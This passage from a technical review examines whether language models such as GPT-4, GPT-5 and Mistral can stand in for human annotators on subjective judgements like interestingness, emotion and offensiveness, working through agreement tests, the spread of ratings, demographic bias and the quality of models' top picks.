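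| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | Ana |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | tie |

The model and Ana each did at least as well as the other on four of the five facts. Fact 3 is a tie because Ben and Cleo disagreed, so either answer matches one of them.

Five facts are too few for a test. Suppose that over 100 facts the model is closer on 10, Ana is closer on 15 and the rest are ties. The model's rate is 85% and Ana's is 90%. Let $\bar d$ be the difference of 0.05 in Ana's favour and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences on individual facts, which is 0.5 here. The test statistic is

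$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.05 - \varepsilon}{0.05}$$

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. With the same labels, the model would therefore beat Ana if she were an expert ($t$ = −3) but not if she were a crowd worker ($t$ = −1).

The margin is deliberate. Experts are expensive, and it represents how much label quality the researcher is willing to give up to save the experts' time. But it also means a model can pass even if it is a worse annotator than the people it replaces. In the experiments, nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05 and nearly every one passed with margins above 0.3, so researchers need to justify the margin before they see the result.

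With plain instructions and no worked examples, GPT-4o passed on six of ten datasets, but its raw agreement didn't reliably predict which ones. In a task with 16 ways to describe how two words are related, it matched the majority on only 38% of items and still passed, because two people agreed on just 33%. It failed at comparing chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority on 68%. The same explanation doesn't work for GPT-4's 44% on the cooking facts, because that question had only two answers.

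The test has a weakness when nearly all items get the same label. In one set of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues concede that a model giving everything the top score would pass, because it would tie on almost every item. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels. Testing a model on the cooking facts would require this correction, since people found most of them interesting.

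A model does best on this test by always predicting the majority label, or the average for numerical scores. That goal suits an assistant that has to choose one fact for everybody, but not a researcher who wants to know how much tastes differ.

### When people barely agree

The alternative annotator test assumes that the same few people label every item, which is rarely true in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. If $\alpha_h$ is the agreement among people and $\alpha_m$ the agreement with the model included, the model passes when

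$$\alpha_m + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_h) > \alpha_h$$

in at least about 95% of the samples. In other words, adding the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth.

The study tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All the models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. People's agreement on persuasiveness was 0.31, but adding a model reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

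When people hardly agree with each other, even a model that labels at random can pass the test. Replacing one annotator in a panel of three changes two of the three pairs, so a random model removes about two thirds of the original agreement. That loss is within the permitted margin when $\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha_h < 0.1(1-\alpha_h)$, or when human agreement, $\alpha_h$, is below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random models began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

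Agreement on many questions of taste doesn't reach that level. Most of the datasets in which people chose the picture, video or voice they preferred had an alpha below 0.2, and one was as low as 0.01. A team that finds such low agreement on interestingness should first try a clearer question or a more specific audience. If neither helps, there may be no shared reaction for a model to predict.

A model can also pass overall but fail for some groups of raters. Four models passed when their safety ratings of chatbot conversations were compared with those of all the human raters. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For interestingness, groups that differ in knowledge, such as beginner and experienced cooks, may matter as much.

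### Whether a model should replace people

Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of models with doctoral students on political texts is the strongest recent case for replacing human labelers with models. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average agreement with each other (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers' agreement with the students was lower throughout.

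The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. On the questions where the students agreed more, the models matched a student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when it differs from a model's, since the text or the instructions may be unclear.

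To support this, they rewrote the instructions for one question. The students' alpha with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' alpha with the students reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two older, smaller models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

This is good evidence for tasks in which annotators apply a definition, although the comparison somewhat favoured the models, because the students had no training or practice and GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions. The evidence is weaker where the students disagreed with each other. On whether a speech was emotive, probably the question closest to a reader's reaction, their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance, so a model could match their level of agreement by labelling at random.

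In *From Text to Emotion*, Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024) argue that the human labels may be worse than GPT-4's. They had GPT-4 name the emotions in texts from three collections, then selected the texts where its labels had nothing in common with the human ones. Four students chose the more accurate set of labels for each text without knowing which set was GPT-4's. They preferred GPT-4's on 62%, 68% and 71% of these texts, depending on the collection. Scoring GPT-4 against the original labels would have counted the labels the students preferred as errors.

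The result shows that a human reference label can be a poor standard, particularly when annotators have to choose from a long list. GPT-4 did best on the collection with 28 possible labels. But the judges were only four students from one university, and they may have preferred whichever label sounded most plausible. GPT-4's lead was smallest on the collection of people's own accounts of times they had felt a particular emotion. When a student preferred GPT-4's label there, that label may have fit the text better but been less accurate about what the writer felt.

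This problem would be worse for interestingness, because two people can disagree about whether a fact is interesting without either being wrong. When labeling emotions, a student can reread the text and decide that "angry" fits better than "sad".

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement alone is not sufficient evidence. They distinguish reliability, getting consistent results, from validity, measuring the intended thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A model can also be reliable without being valid, as GPT-4o was when it kept choosing the second photograph.

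Comparing a model's labels with human labels is a test of validity only if the human labels are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use a popular collection of rated summaries. The original annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5, comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies asked models to judge one or two at a time, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and in one case gave no definition of fluency. A high correlation between ratings collected in such different ways doesn't show what either set measures.

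They also object to treating disagreement between people as a defect. On contested questions such as hate speech, it can show that a text affects some groups differently from others. Models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with models makes the labels look better but removes that information.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly discussing different tasks. Clearer instructions can settle whether a speech is about taxes, but they can't make a professional baker and a beginner equally curious about yeast. For interestingness, Chehbouni and colleagues' objection is more serious. A study that uses a model should still publish how people's reactions varied on at least a sample of the items. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test for this purpose, in which a model also fails if it makes the labels agree too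 much.

### Poor agreement and useful labels

A model's labels can be useful even when they match people's labels poorly. In *Social Orientation*, Morrill, Deng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 30,021 comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors. Each comment got one of eight labels for the writer's attitude, such as "Warm-Agreeable" or "Arrogant-Calculating". Three people also labelled a sample. Any two of them agreed on 47% to 59% of the comments, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. GPT-4 agreed with them on only 20% to 30%.

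GPT-4 could not replace the annotators by the standards above. But Morrill and colleagues wanted to use its labels to predict which discussions would end in a personal attack. A small language model given the comments and GPT-4's labels predicted this correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best earlier method. Half of the discussions ended in an attack, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

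A gain of 1.8 percentage points is small, but the labels helped more when there were few discussions to learn from. A simple formula based only on how often each label appeared did better than a language model given the full text, until the training data grew to about a fifth of the collection. The labels in that comparison came from a cheaper model trained to imitate GPT-4, and they matched GPT-4's own labels only 35% of the time.

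Labels this inaccurate can still help because GPT-4 and the annotators mostly disagreed about neighbouring attitudes, such as "Cold" and "Arrogant-Calculating", and either one is a warning sign. Consistent errors also do little harm, because the formula is fitted to what each label predicts, even if the label names the wrong attitude.

Interestingness labels could be useful in the same way. If GPT-4's labels helped predict which cooks would finish a recipe, a company could use them for that even if people would have chosen different labels. But it couldn't report that cooks find the facts GPT-4 labeled interesting to be interesting, because that is a claim about people's reactions, and the 44% agreement is evidence against it.

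## Where model labels depart from people's: averages, spread and reasons

A model can predict people's average rating of an item and still miss how much they disagree about it, or why they find it interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) looked for mismatches in all three, using maths problems. The 12 models tested included GPT-5 and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, but not GPT-4.

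### Averages

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with college-level maths through Prolific. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult they were from 0 to 100. Eight of the ten came from American school competitions, either unchanged or with a change such as smaller numbers or one step fewer. Everyone also saw an elaborate system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", included to catch careless raters. The study used 18 problems in all, and each model rated every problem 20 times under nearly the same instructions.

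Mishra and colleagues compared the average ratings using R², the square of Pearson's correlation. R² between models and people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, with the highest values coming from Mistral's models. R² between two random halves of the human raters was only 0.72.

The best model's R² of 0.78 can exceed the human figure of 0.72 for two reasons. With so few problems, the human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87. It also comes from comparing two half-sized panels, while each model is compared with the full panel. After the Spearman–Brown correction, the reliability of the full panel's average is about 0.92, which is also the highest R² expected even from a perfect predictor. The best model's result is therefore good, with some room for improvement.

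The ranking of the models is less certain. With 18 problems, an R² of 0.78 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.91, which includes most of the other models' scores. A set that contains "What is 28 + 13?" is also easier to rank than a set of similar competition problems. Still, even the lowest R², 0.48, is a correlation of 0.69, so every model predicted people's average interestingness ratings to some extent.

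### Interest and difficulty

The models may have reached those averages partly by rating harder problems as more interesting. Mishra and colleagues calculated how closely each rater's interest and difficulty scores were correlated. The average R² was 0.47 for people and 0.86 for GPT-5. For the four models they class as reasoning models, it was at least 0.90, and for o3 it was 0.96. A tutoring program that used o3 to pick interesting problems would mostly pick difficult ones.

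The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The human figure is an average over individuals, each of whom rated ten problems once. Noise in these single ratings weakens the measured link between interest and difficulty. If one person's ratings of interest and difficulty each had a reliability of 0.7, an underlying R² of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.44. A fairer comparison would use people's average interest and difficulty ratings for each problem, because averaging removes most of the noise.

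Randomness in a model's answers can lower R². Mistral 7B's R² was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 but 0.41 at a temperature of 1, where its answers vary more. Noise may not fully explain the people's results, though. Their R² varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some people may enjoy hard problems while others don't care how hard a problem is.

The reasoning models also wrote less working before rating a problem as uninteresting. But they wrote more for problems they judged difficult, so the length of their reasoning may reflect only difficulty, not interest. On harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the link between length and interest disappeared.

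### The spread of ratings

Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 every time. The averages match exactly, but the model gives no hint that one person was bored and another was fascinated. The Wasserstein distance measures this kind of difference. For two sets of $n$ ratings, it puts each set in order, from lowest to highest, and averages the gaps between the ratings in the same position:

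$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest human rating and $y_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest model rating. In the example, the gaps are 30, 10, 10 and 30, so the distance is 20 points. When the sets have different sizes, the distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each rating counted as an equal share of its set.

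| Model's four ratings | Average | Distance from 20, 40, 60, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 40, 60, 80, 100 | 70 | 20 |
| 80, 20, 60, 40 | 50 | 0 |

As the middle row shows, a model whose ratings have the same spread as people's can also be 20 points away if all its ratings are too high, so a large distance doesn't prove that a model's ratings are too narrow. A researcher can separate the two problems by shifting the model's ratings until their average matches people's and then measuring the distance again.

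Mishra and colleagues calculated the distance for each problem and averaged it over the set. They ran most models at two temperatures, but o3 and GPT-5 allow only the default:

| Compared with people's ratings of interest | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 or default |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 12.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 235B, reasoning version | 20.4 | 19.8 |
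| Qwen 235B, standard version | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 | | 21.2 |
| o3 | | 21.9 |

Two random halves of the human raters were 9.5 points apart. Only Mistral 7B had a confidence interval that overlapped with the human one.

The 9.5-point difference between the two halves of the human raters gives a rough sense of how large a distance of 21 points is. Most problems had about 15 people in each half, and for groups of that size to differ by 9.5 points, people's ratings of a single problem would need a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 24 points. A model that always gave each problem its median human rating would then be about 16 to 21 points away from people's ratings. GPT-5 and o3 are at or slightly above the top of that range, as one would expect if their ratings of a given problem barely varied, perhaps with some ratings too high or too low as well.

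The same problem appeared in ratings of difficulty, where two halves of the human raters were 9.2 points apart and o3 was 23.7 points from people. The narrow spread therefore doesn't seem limited to ratings of interest.

### Reasons

Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 Olympiad about why they find problems interesting. The contestants rated the importance of 11 features, such as an elegant solution, a surprising result and a natural problem statement, from "not important" to "very important". Each model answered a similar questionnaire 50 times.

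The contestants used the whole four-level range for every feature, while most models used only one or two levels for each. Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B were the exceptions, and their answers were fairly similar to the contestants'.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that people and models are generally misaligned on why problems are interesting. Their result supports a weaker claim, since much of the mismatch may again come from the narrow spread of the models' answers. If contestants are evenly divided over whether surprise matters, a model that always answers "quite important" misses the division without favoring a different reason.

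The wording of the question differed too. The contestants rated what makes a problem interesting "to you", while the models rated what generally makes a problem interesting. The general wording may have made the models' answers more alike, but nobody has tested whether they would have varied more if the prompt had asked about personal taste.

The contestants also chose reasons for their ratings of particular problems, most often a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, or an elegant solution. Most problems had only one or two raters, too few for a problem-by-problem comparison with a model. The cooking facts are clearer evidence that reasons differ, because GPT-4 and the experts judged the same facts, and GPT-4 named informativeness where the experts named novelty.

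### Guessing how an event felt

GPT-4 did better on appraisals, the quick evaluations that Silvia's theory treats as the source of interest. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) used 1,200 short descriptions of emotional events in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*. The people who lived through the events had rated them from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden, pleasant or familiar each event was. Five other people had read each description and guessed those ratings. Ruder and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same task.

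GPT-4's typical error (root mean square) was 1.45 points, and the human readers' was 1.57. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the readers on all 21 appraisals.

GPT-4's lead over human readers disappeared when Ruder and colleagues added one question to the prompt asking how confident the model was. Its average error over five answers was then 1.61, slightly higher than the readers'. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4 was about as good as a human reader.

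The readers were also an easy standard to match. If people had used the five ratings equally often, an annotator who always answered 3 would have had an error of 1.41. The real ratings are probably less even, so a constant answer would do worse on some appraisals, but an error of about 1.5 still means a lot of guesswork. GPT-4 and the readers both did clearly better on pleasantness, with errors of 1.11 and 1.23.

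Taking a majority vote of the five answers reduced the reported error to 1.12 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the readers. GPT-4's improvement is hard to explain. In a separate check on 108 descriptions, two runs of GPT-4 differed by only about 0.61 points, so chance contributed little to each answer. Removing all of this variation should reduce an error of 1.61 to only about 1.55. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so the voting figures may come from a different calculation than the single-answer figures.

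GPT-4's votes varied less than the readers' votes. The readers had no clear majority on 22% of ratings, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

### Which comments divide people

People disagree more about some texts than others, and a useful model of their reactions would show which ones. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 options (27 emotions and "neutral"). GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures.

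For each comment, Inoshita and colleagues turned the labels into two sets of shares, $p$ for people and $q$ for the model. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each set with $m$, the average of the two:

$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the model have no label in common. It averaged between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection, scored 0.30.

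They measured uncertainty with entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and 1 when the choices split evenly between two. The rank correlation between people's entropy and the model's was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. A comment that divided the annotators was therefore only slightly more likely to produce varied answers from a model.

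Some of this shortfall comes from the human labels. With three to five annotators, a comment can look unanimous by chance, and another small panel would not have produced the same entropies. Inoshita and colleagues give no figure for how closely two human panels match, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human ceiling. RoBERTa's scores may also be inflated, because its training data could have included some of the 2,000 test comments.

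Even on comments that people labeled unanimously, the models' divergence from people's labels was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. One extra label can produce a divergence of 0.31, for example if everyone chose "gratitude" and a model always chose both "gratitude" and "joy". The study's title therefore slightly understates the models' errors, since they often missed the label as well as the uncertainty.

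In a second dataset, a narrow spread improved one model's score. The four models rated how positive, how stirring and how dominant 2,000 sentences felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error, 0.41 points, because its ratings stayed near the middle. Their standard deviations across the sentences were 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's ratings. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger average error, 0.51, but its ratings correlated more closely with people's. A team choosing a model by average error alone would have picked Qwen3-8B, whose ratings barely distinguished between sentences.

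### Evaluative language

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, the task was to label sentences from TED talks, which are short popular lectures. Annotators decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they marked whether it expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students worked in pairs on 22 talks. An experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and three open models were compared with that linguist. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

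| | Evaluative or not | Emotion | Judgement of people | Assessment of things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Models with the linguist | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with the linguist on the three categories more than the students agreed with each other. This is some evidence that a model can replace a beginner, but weaker evidence that the models' labels were right, because they were compared with only one person's reading and the best agreement was only 0.47.

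The models also shared the students' main difficulty, which was telling judgements of people from emotions. Such judgements are often implied, and a sentence can express both at once. When one speaker mentioned people who didn't like some music, one student labelled the sentence as an emotion and the other as a judgement of those people. The models tended to label such sentences as emotion. They found 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as emotional, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled as judgements.

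### What separates the good cases from the bad

Models do best when a text's wording makes the answer obvious. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how directly people's wording reveals it. The score combined how close in meaning the emotion's name was to the comments with that label and how often those comments contained a word associated with the emotion. The score's rank correlation with the models' success was 0.51. The models followed people's labels well for gratitude, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.76, since grateful people usually write "thanks". For realization, the moment of understanding something, the correlations were 0.06 to 0.18.

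The link may partly reflect how reliable the human labels are. People probably agree more about gratitude than about realization, and no model can match labels that are mostly noise. Dividing each emotion's correlation by its own noise ceiling would show how much of the pattern is due to the models.

Still, the other studies fit the same pattern. GPT-4 guessed pleasantness well and familiarity less well. A description of a car accident makes it obvious the event was unpleasant, but may not mention whether the writer had been in one before. Human readers had the same difficulty, and both their errors and GPT-4's shrank as descriptions got longer, up to about 400 to 500 characters. A better model wouldn't help much when the description leaves out the necessary information.

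This suggests that judging interestingness involves several tasks, some harder than others, and that specificity is easier to judge from the text than novelty. The averages for the maths problems could be good because a problem's length, steps and numbers are visible and affect most people's interest in a similar way. The models may not have relied only on difficulty, because most of the Mistral models predicted people's interest well but predicted people's ratings of difficulty poorly.

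Whether a model is predicting the average or the spread of people's ratings matters as much as which quality it is rating. Averaging over 30 people cancels out most differences in taste, so a model can predict the average without any information about individuals. Predicting the spread requires information about which differences between readers matter for a particular item, and the text may not contain any.

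### Whose judgement the labels resemble

When people disagree, a model's single answer will be closer to some people's answers than to others'. There is no good evidence yet on whose sense of what is interesting GPT-4's labels resemble. The closest studies are about offensiveness and politeness, for which the public dataset POPQUORN records each rater's age, gender, race and education.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness, on five-point scales. They then estimated how the gap between a model's rating and a person's varied with the person's demographics. The gap was 0.19 to 0.22 points larger for Black raters than for White raters on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points larger on politeness. The offensiveness gap also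 grew by about 0.01 points with each year of age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Gender made no clear difference.

These effects are small on a five-point scale, and raters' backgrounds explained little of their overall disagreement with the models. Schäfer and colleagues therefore conclude that neither model has a single default persona. The models' labels are better described as leaning towards some groups' ratings than as the opinion of a typical young White person.

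Newer and more varied models show a similar lean. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. They compared the distribution of each group's ratings with the model's, using earth mover's distance (another name for the Wasserstein distance). All the models were closest to college-educated raters, and nearly all were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was about 0.19 scale points, similar to the gap Schäfer and colleagues found. The gap shrank after they adjusted for the smaller number of Black raters, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

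Comparing whole distributions matters here because groups can have the same average but different spreads. On one comment about abortion laws, four men gave ratings near the middle of the scale, while two of four women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Both groups had the same mean, so a model scored against the mean would seem to represent them equally well.

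Occhipinti and colleagues tried to bring models' ratings closer to those of particular groups by adding a description such as the rater's race or gender to the prompt. Among the 12 instruction-following models, the match with the named groups' ratings improved for five, worsened for five and stayed the same for two. The prompts improved the match for White raters and men but worsened it for Black and Asian raters and women. On offensiveness, asking for a Black rater's judgement moved the models' ratings about 0.3 points further from Black raters' actual ratings.

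Naming a group in the prompt seems to have led the models to stereotype it. Black raters scored comments as 0.21 points more offensive than the overall average, but naming them in the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.32 points. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet asking for a woman's judgement raised the models' scores by 0.16 points.

GPT-5.2 has the same weakness with older raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used it to estimate the average offensiveness rating in each age group. With a plain prompt, the estimate was off by 14.1 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34 and by 27.9 for those aged 50 and over. Telling the model to adopt the rater's demographic profile did not reduce the error for the older group, which was 28.4 points. Across the eight models in the study, such prompts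 gave the most variable results and were often the worst option.

A change in a model's answer after a demographic prompt doesn't prove that the prompt works. As a placebo, Schäfer and colleagues told the models the rater's star sign, height and house number. These details sometimes changed the ratings as much as demographic details did, though not in a consistent direction. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) notes that there is still no settled explanation for why demographic prompts help in some cases and hurt in others.

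This evidence supports only limited conclusions about interestingness. The studies by Schäfer, Occhipinti and Mehrotra and their colleagues share much of the same data, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Race may matter less for interest in a cooking fact than for offence, and cooking experience may matter more. Still, the results give a reason to doubt one-line personas, as do GPT-4o's unchanged choices between photographs. A team labelling facts for experienced cooks should check the labels against ratings from such cooks.

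### Why the spread is so narrow

The best-tested explanation is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text-continuing model to answer requests. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 models before and after it, measuring how evenly each model's probability was spread over the five possible ratings. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (an even spread), the average fell from 0.92 to 0.27.

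Undoing that training wouldn't solve the problem. The untuned models spread their probability almost evenly over the scale, and their ratings matched people's distributions about 0.3 scale points worse than the tuned models' did. The experiment didn't cover interestingness, and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B came close to people's spread on the maths problems.

Researchers have also tested whether raising the temperature brings models' ratings closer to people's. Going from 0.3 to 1 brought Mistral 7B more than six points closer to people's distribution of interest ratings and Mistral 24B about three points closer, but most of the other models moved by about one point or less. On the Reddit comments, the divergence of all four models fell as the temperature rose, but it was still at least 0.45 at the highest setting. Temperature only rescales the probabilities a model already assigns to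 each answer, so if nearly all the probability is on a rating of 70, sampling more randomly still produces mostly 70s.

Reasoning before answering might also lead a model to the same conclusion each time, but the maths results offer little support for this. The reasoning version of Qwen 235B was slightly closer to people than the standard version, and DeepSeek R1, which also reasons, was closer than most models that don't. But o3, another reasoning model, was the furthest away. The models in each comparison differ in more than whether they reason, so these results can't settle the question.

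The simplest explanation is that 20 runs of one model lack the varied knowledge and tastes of 20 people, but nobody has tested how much of the gap this explains for interestingness. Demographic prompts partly test the idea by adding differences between raters. They mostly failed, but race and gender may be the wrong differences to add. A better experiment would describe in the prompt what each reader knows, such as which kinds of maths problem they have solved, and check whether the ratings then spread out as people's do. Combining several models is another way to add variety.

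A model's ratings may vary as much as people's overall, but on different items. Mistral 7B could have come close to people on the maths problems because its answers were noisy on every problem, including those on which people agreed. The distance is an average over problems, so it can't rule this out. A researcher can check by calculating the standard deviation of people's ratings and of the model's ratings for each item, then correlating the two across items. Inoshita and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Reddit comments using entropy, and the correlation stayed near 0.2 for all four models even at the highest temperature.

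## Whether people prefer what the model picks

A voice assistant shows a cook one fact at a time, so the cook needs the few facts that a model ranks first to be good. How closely the model's labels match people's over a whole collection does not determine how good those few facts are. Vedula and colleagues tested selected facts on real users, but chose those facts using human labels rather than GPT-4.

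### The live test with cooks

The team trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the experts' labels and used it to sort the remaining candidate facts. On 400 test facts, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.80 for interestingness. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing interesting facts and wrongly labelling others as interesting. GPT-3.5, given eight worked examples, scored 0.72. After cleaning the facts by hand, the team had 1,379 to put into a cooking assistant.

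For six weeks, some users got the assistant with facts and others got it without. The team analysed 150 conversations with facts and 300 without. Users said they liked about 66% of the facts. Conversations with facts were 37% longer, and users rated them 40% higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The likes and ratings show what people say they prefer when asked. Conversation length reflects behaviour, but it is a poor measure of interest here because the assistant asked permission before giving a fact during a recipe, and each request added two turns. An increase in how many people finished the recipe or came back would be better evidence. Both figures rose by 5%, but the team reports no significance test for either, and 150 conversations are too few to detect such a small change reliably.

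The 66% is also uncertain. The assistant asked for feedback at most once per conversation, so it probably received no more than 150 answers, which gives a margin of error of at least eight percentage points. Users could also decline a fact during a recipe, so the figure may leave out the least curious cooks. Before the launch, crowd workers had judged the facts more favorably, calling 89% of a sample of 200 both interesting to them and likely to engage users, but they were not cooking at the time.

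The control group saw no facts, so the test shows only that showing these facts was better than showing none. Measuring how much the choice of facts mattered would have required a third group that saw facts picked at random. Vedula and colleagues left using GPT-4 to select facts for future work.

GPT-4's 44% agreement with people doesn't predict how such a test would turn out. If the 75 facts resembled the full set, people also liked between 70% and 100% of the facts GPT-4 called interesting, so its picks could have been anything from excellent to worse than random picks.

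### How good the picks can be

For numerical scores, there is a simple formula for the quality of the picks. Let $X$ be the model's score for an item and $Y$ people's average score, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related by a straight line plus noise), then

$$Y = rX + \text{noise}$$

where $r$ is their correlation. The noise averages zero whatever the model's score is. If the model picks the items with the highest $X$, people's average score for those picks is therefore

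$$E[Y \mid \text{picked}] = r \times i, \qquad i = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of items picked, $z$ is the cut-off that a share $p$ of the scores exceed, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The selection strength, $i$, is how far above average the picks are on the model's own scale. For the top 5%, $z$ is 1.645, $\varphi(z)$ is 0.103 and $i$ is 2.06.

| Share picked | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Perfect selector |
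|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Top 20% | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| Top 5% | 0.62 | 1.03 | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Top 1% | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.13 | 2.67 |

If the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with people's, people would rate the model's top 5% about one standard deviation above the mean on average, half of what a perfect selector would achieve. That is still a useful gain for a company with plenty of candidates. But only about a quarter of those picks would be in people's top 5%, and about one in eight would be below average.

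The formula assumes the model is equally accurate across the scale. A model that separates dull items from good ones, but not good ones from excellent ones, could correlate fairly well with people's ratings and still make poor top picks. Before relying on a model's top choices, a team should have people rate a sample of them alongside some random items.

### Research ideas ranked by GPT-4o

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), Gu and Krenn had 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rate ideas written for them personally. Of these leaders, 104 were in the natural sciences. GPT-4 wrote each idea as a collaboration between the leader and an unnamed colleague, using the titles of both people's recent papers. For about two thirds of the ideas, Gu and Krenn also gave it a pair of scientific concepts from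 a network they had built out of 58 million papers.

The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1. Leaders gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5, which Gu and Krenn counted as highly interesting. These are stated preferences, and fairly cautious ones, since Gu and Krenn take interest to mean that an idea deserves further thought, and even a 5 didn't commit a leader to working on it.

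Gu and Krenn then had GPT-4o rank the 2,996 ideas that came with concept pairs. GPT-4o was given two ideas at a time, along with details such as the researcher's recent paper titles, and chose the more interesting one. They collected between 22,000 and 45,000 of these choices, depending on the model, or roughly 15 to 30 comparisons per idea, and used Elo scores to turn them into a ranking.

Elo comes from chess. Every idea starts with the same score, in this case 1400. Before a comparison between ideas A and B, their current scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ give the probability that A will win:

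$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's score changes by

$$K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and B's score changes by the same amount in the other direction. The constant $K$ sets how fast scores move. With $K = 32$, a common choice, the winner between two new ideas gains 16 points. An idea at 1500 that beats one at 1300 gains only about 8, because the result was expected, but it loses about 24 if it is beaten. An idea can therefore end up near the top without having faced most of the others.

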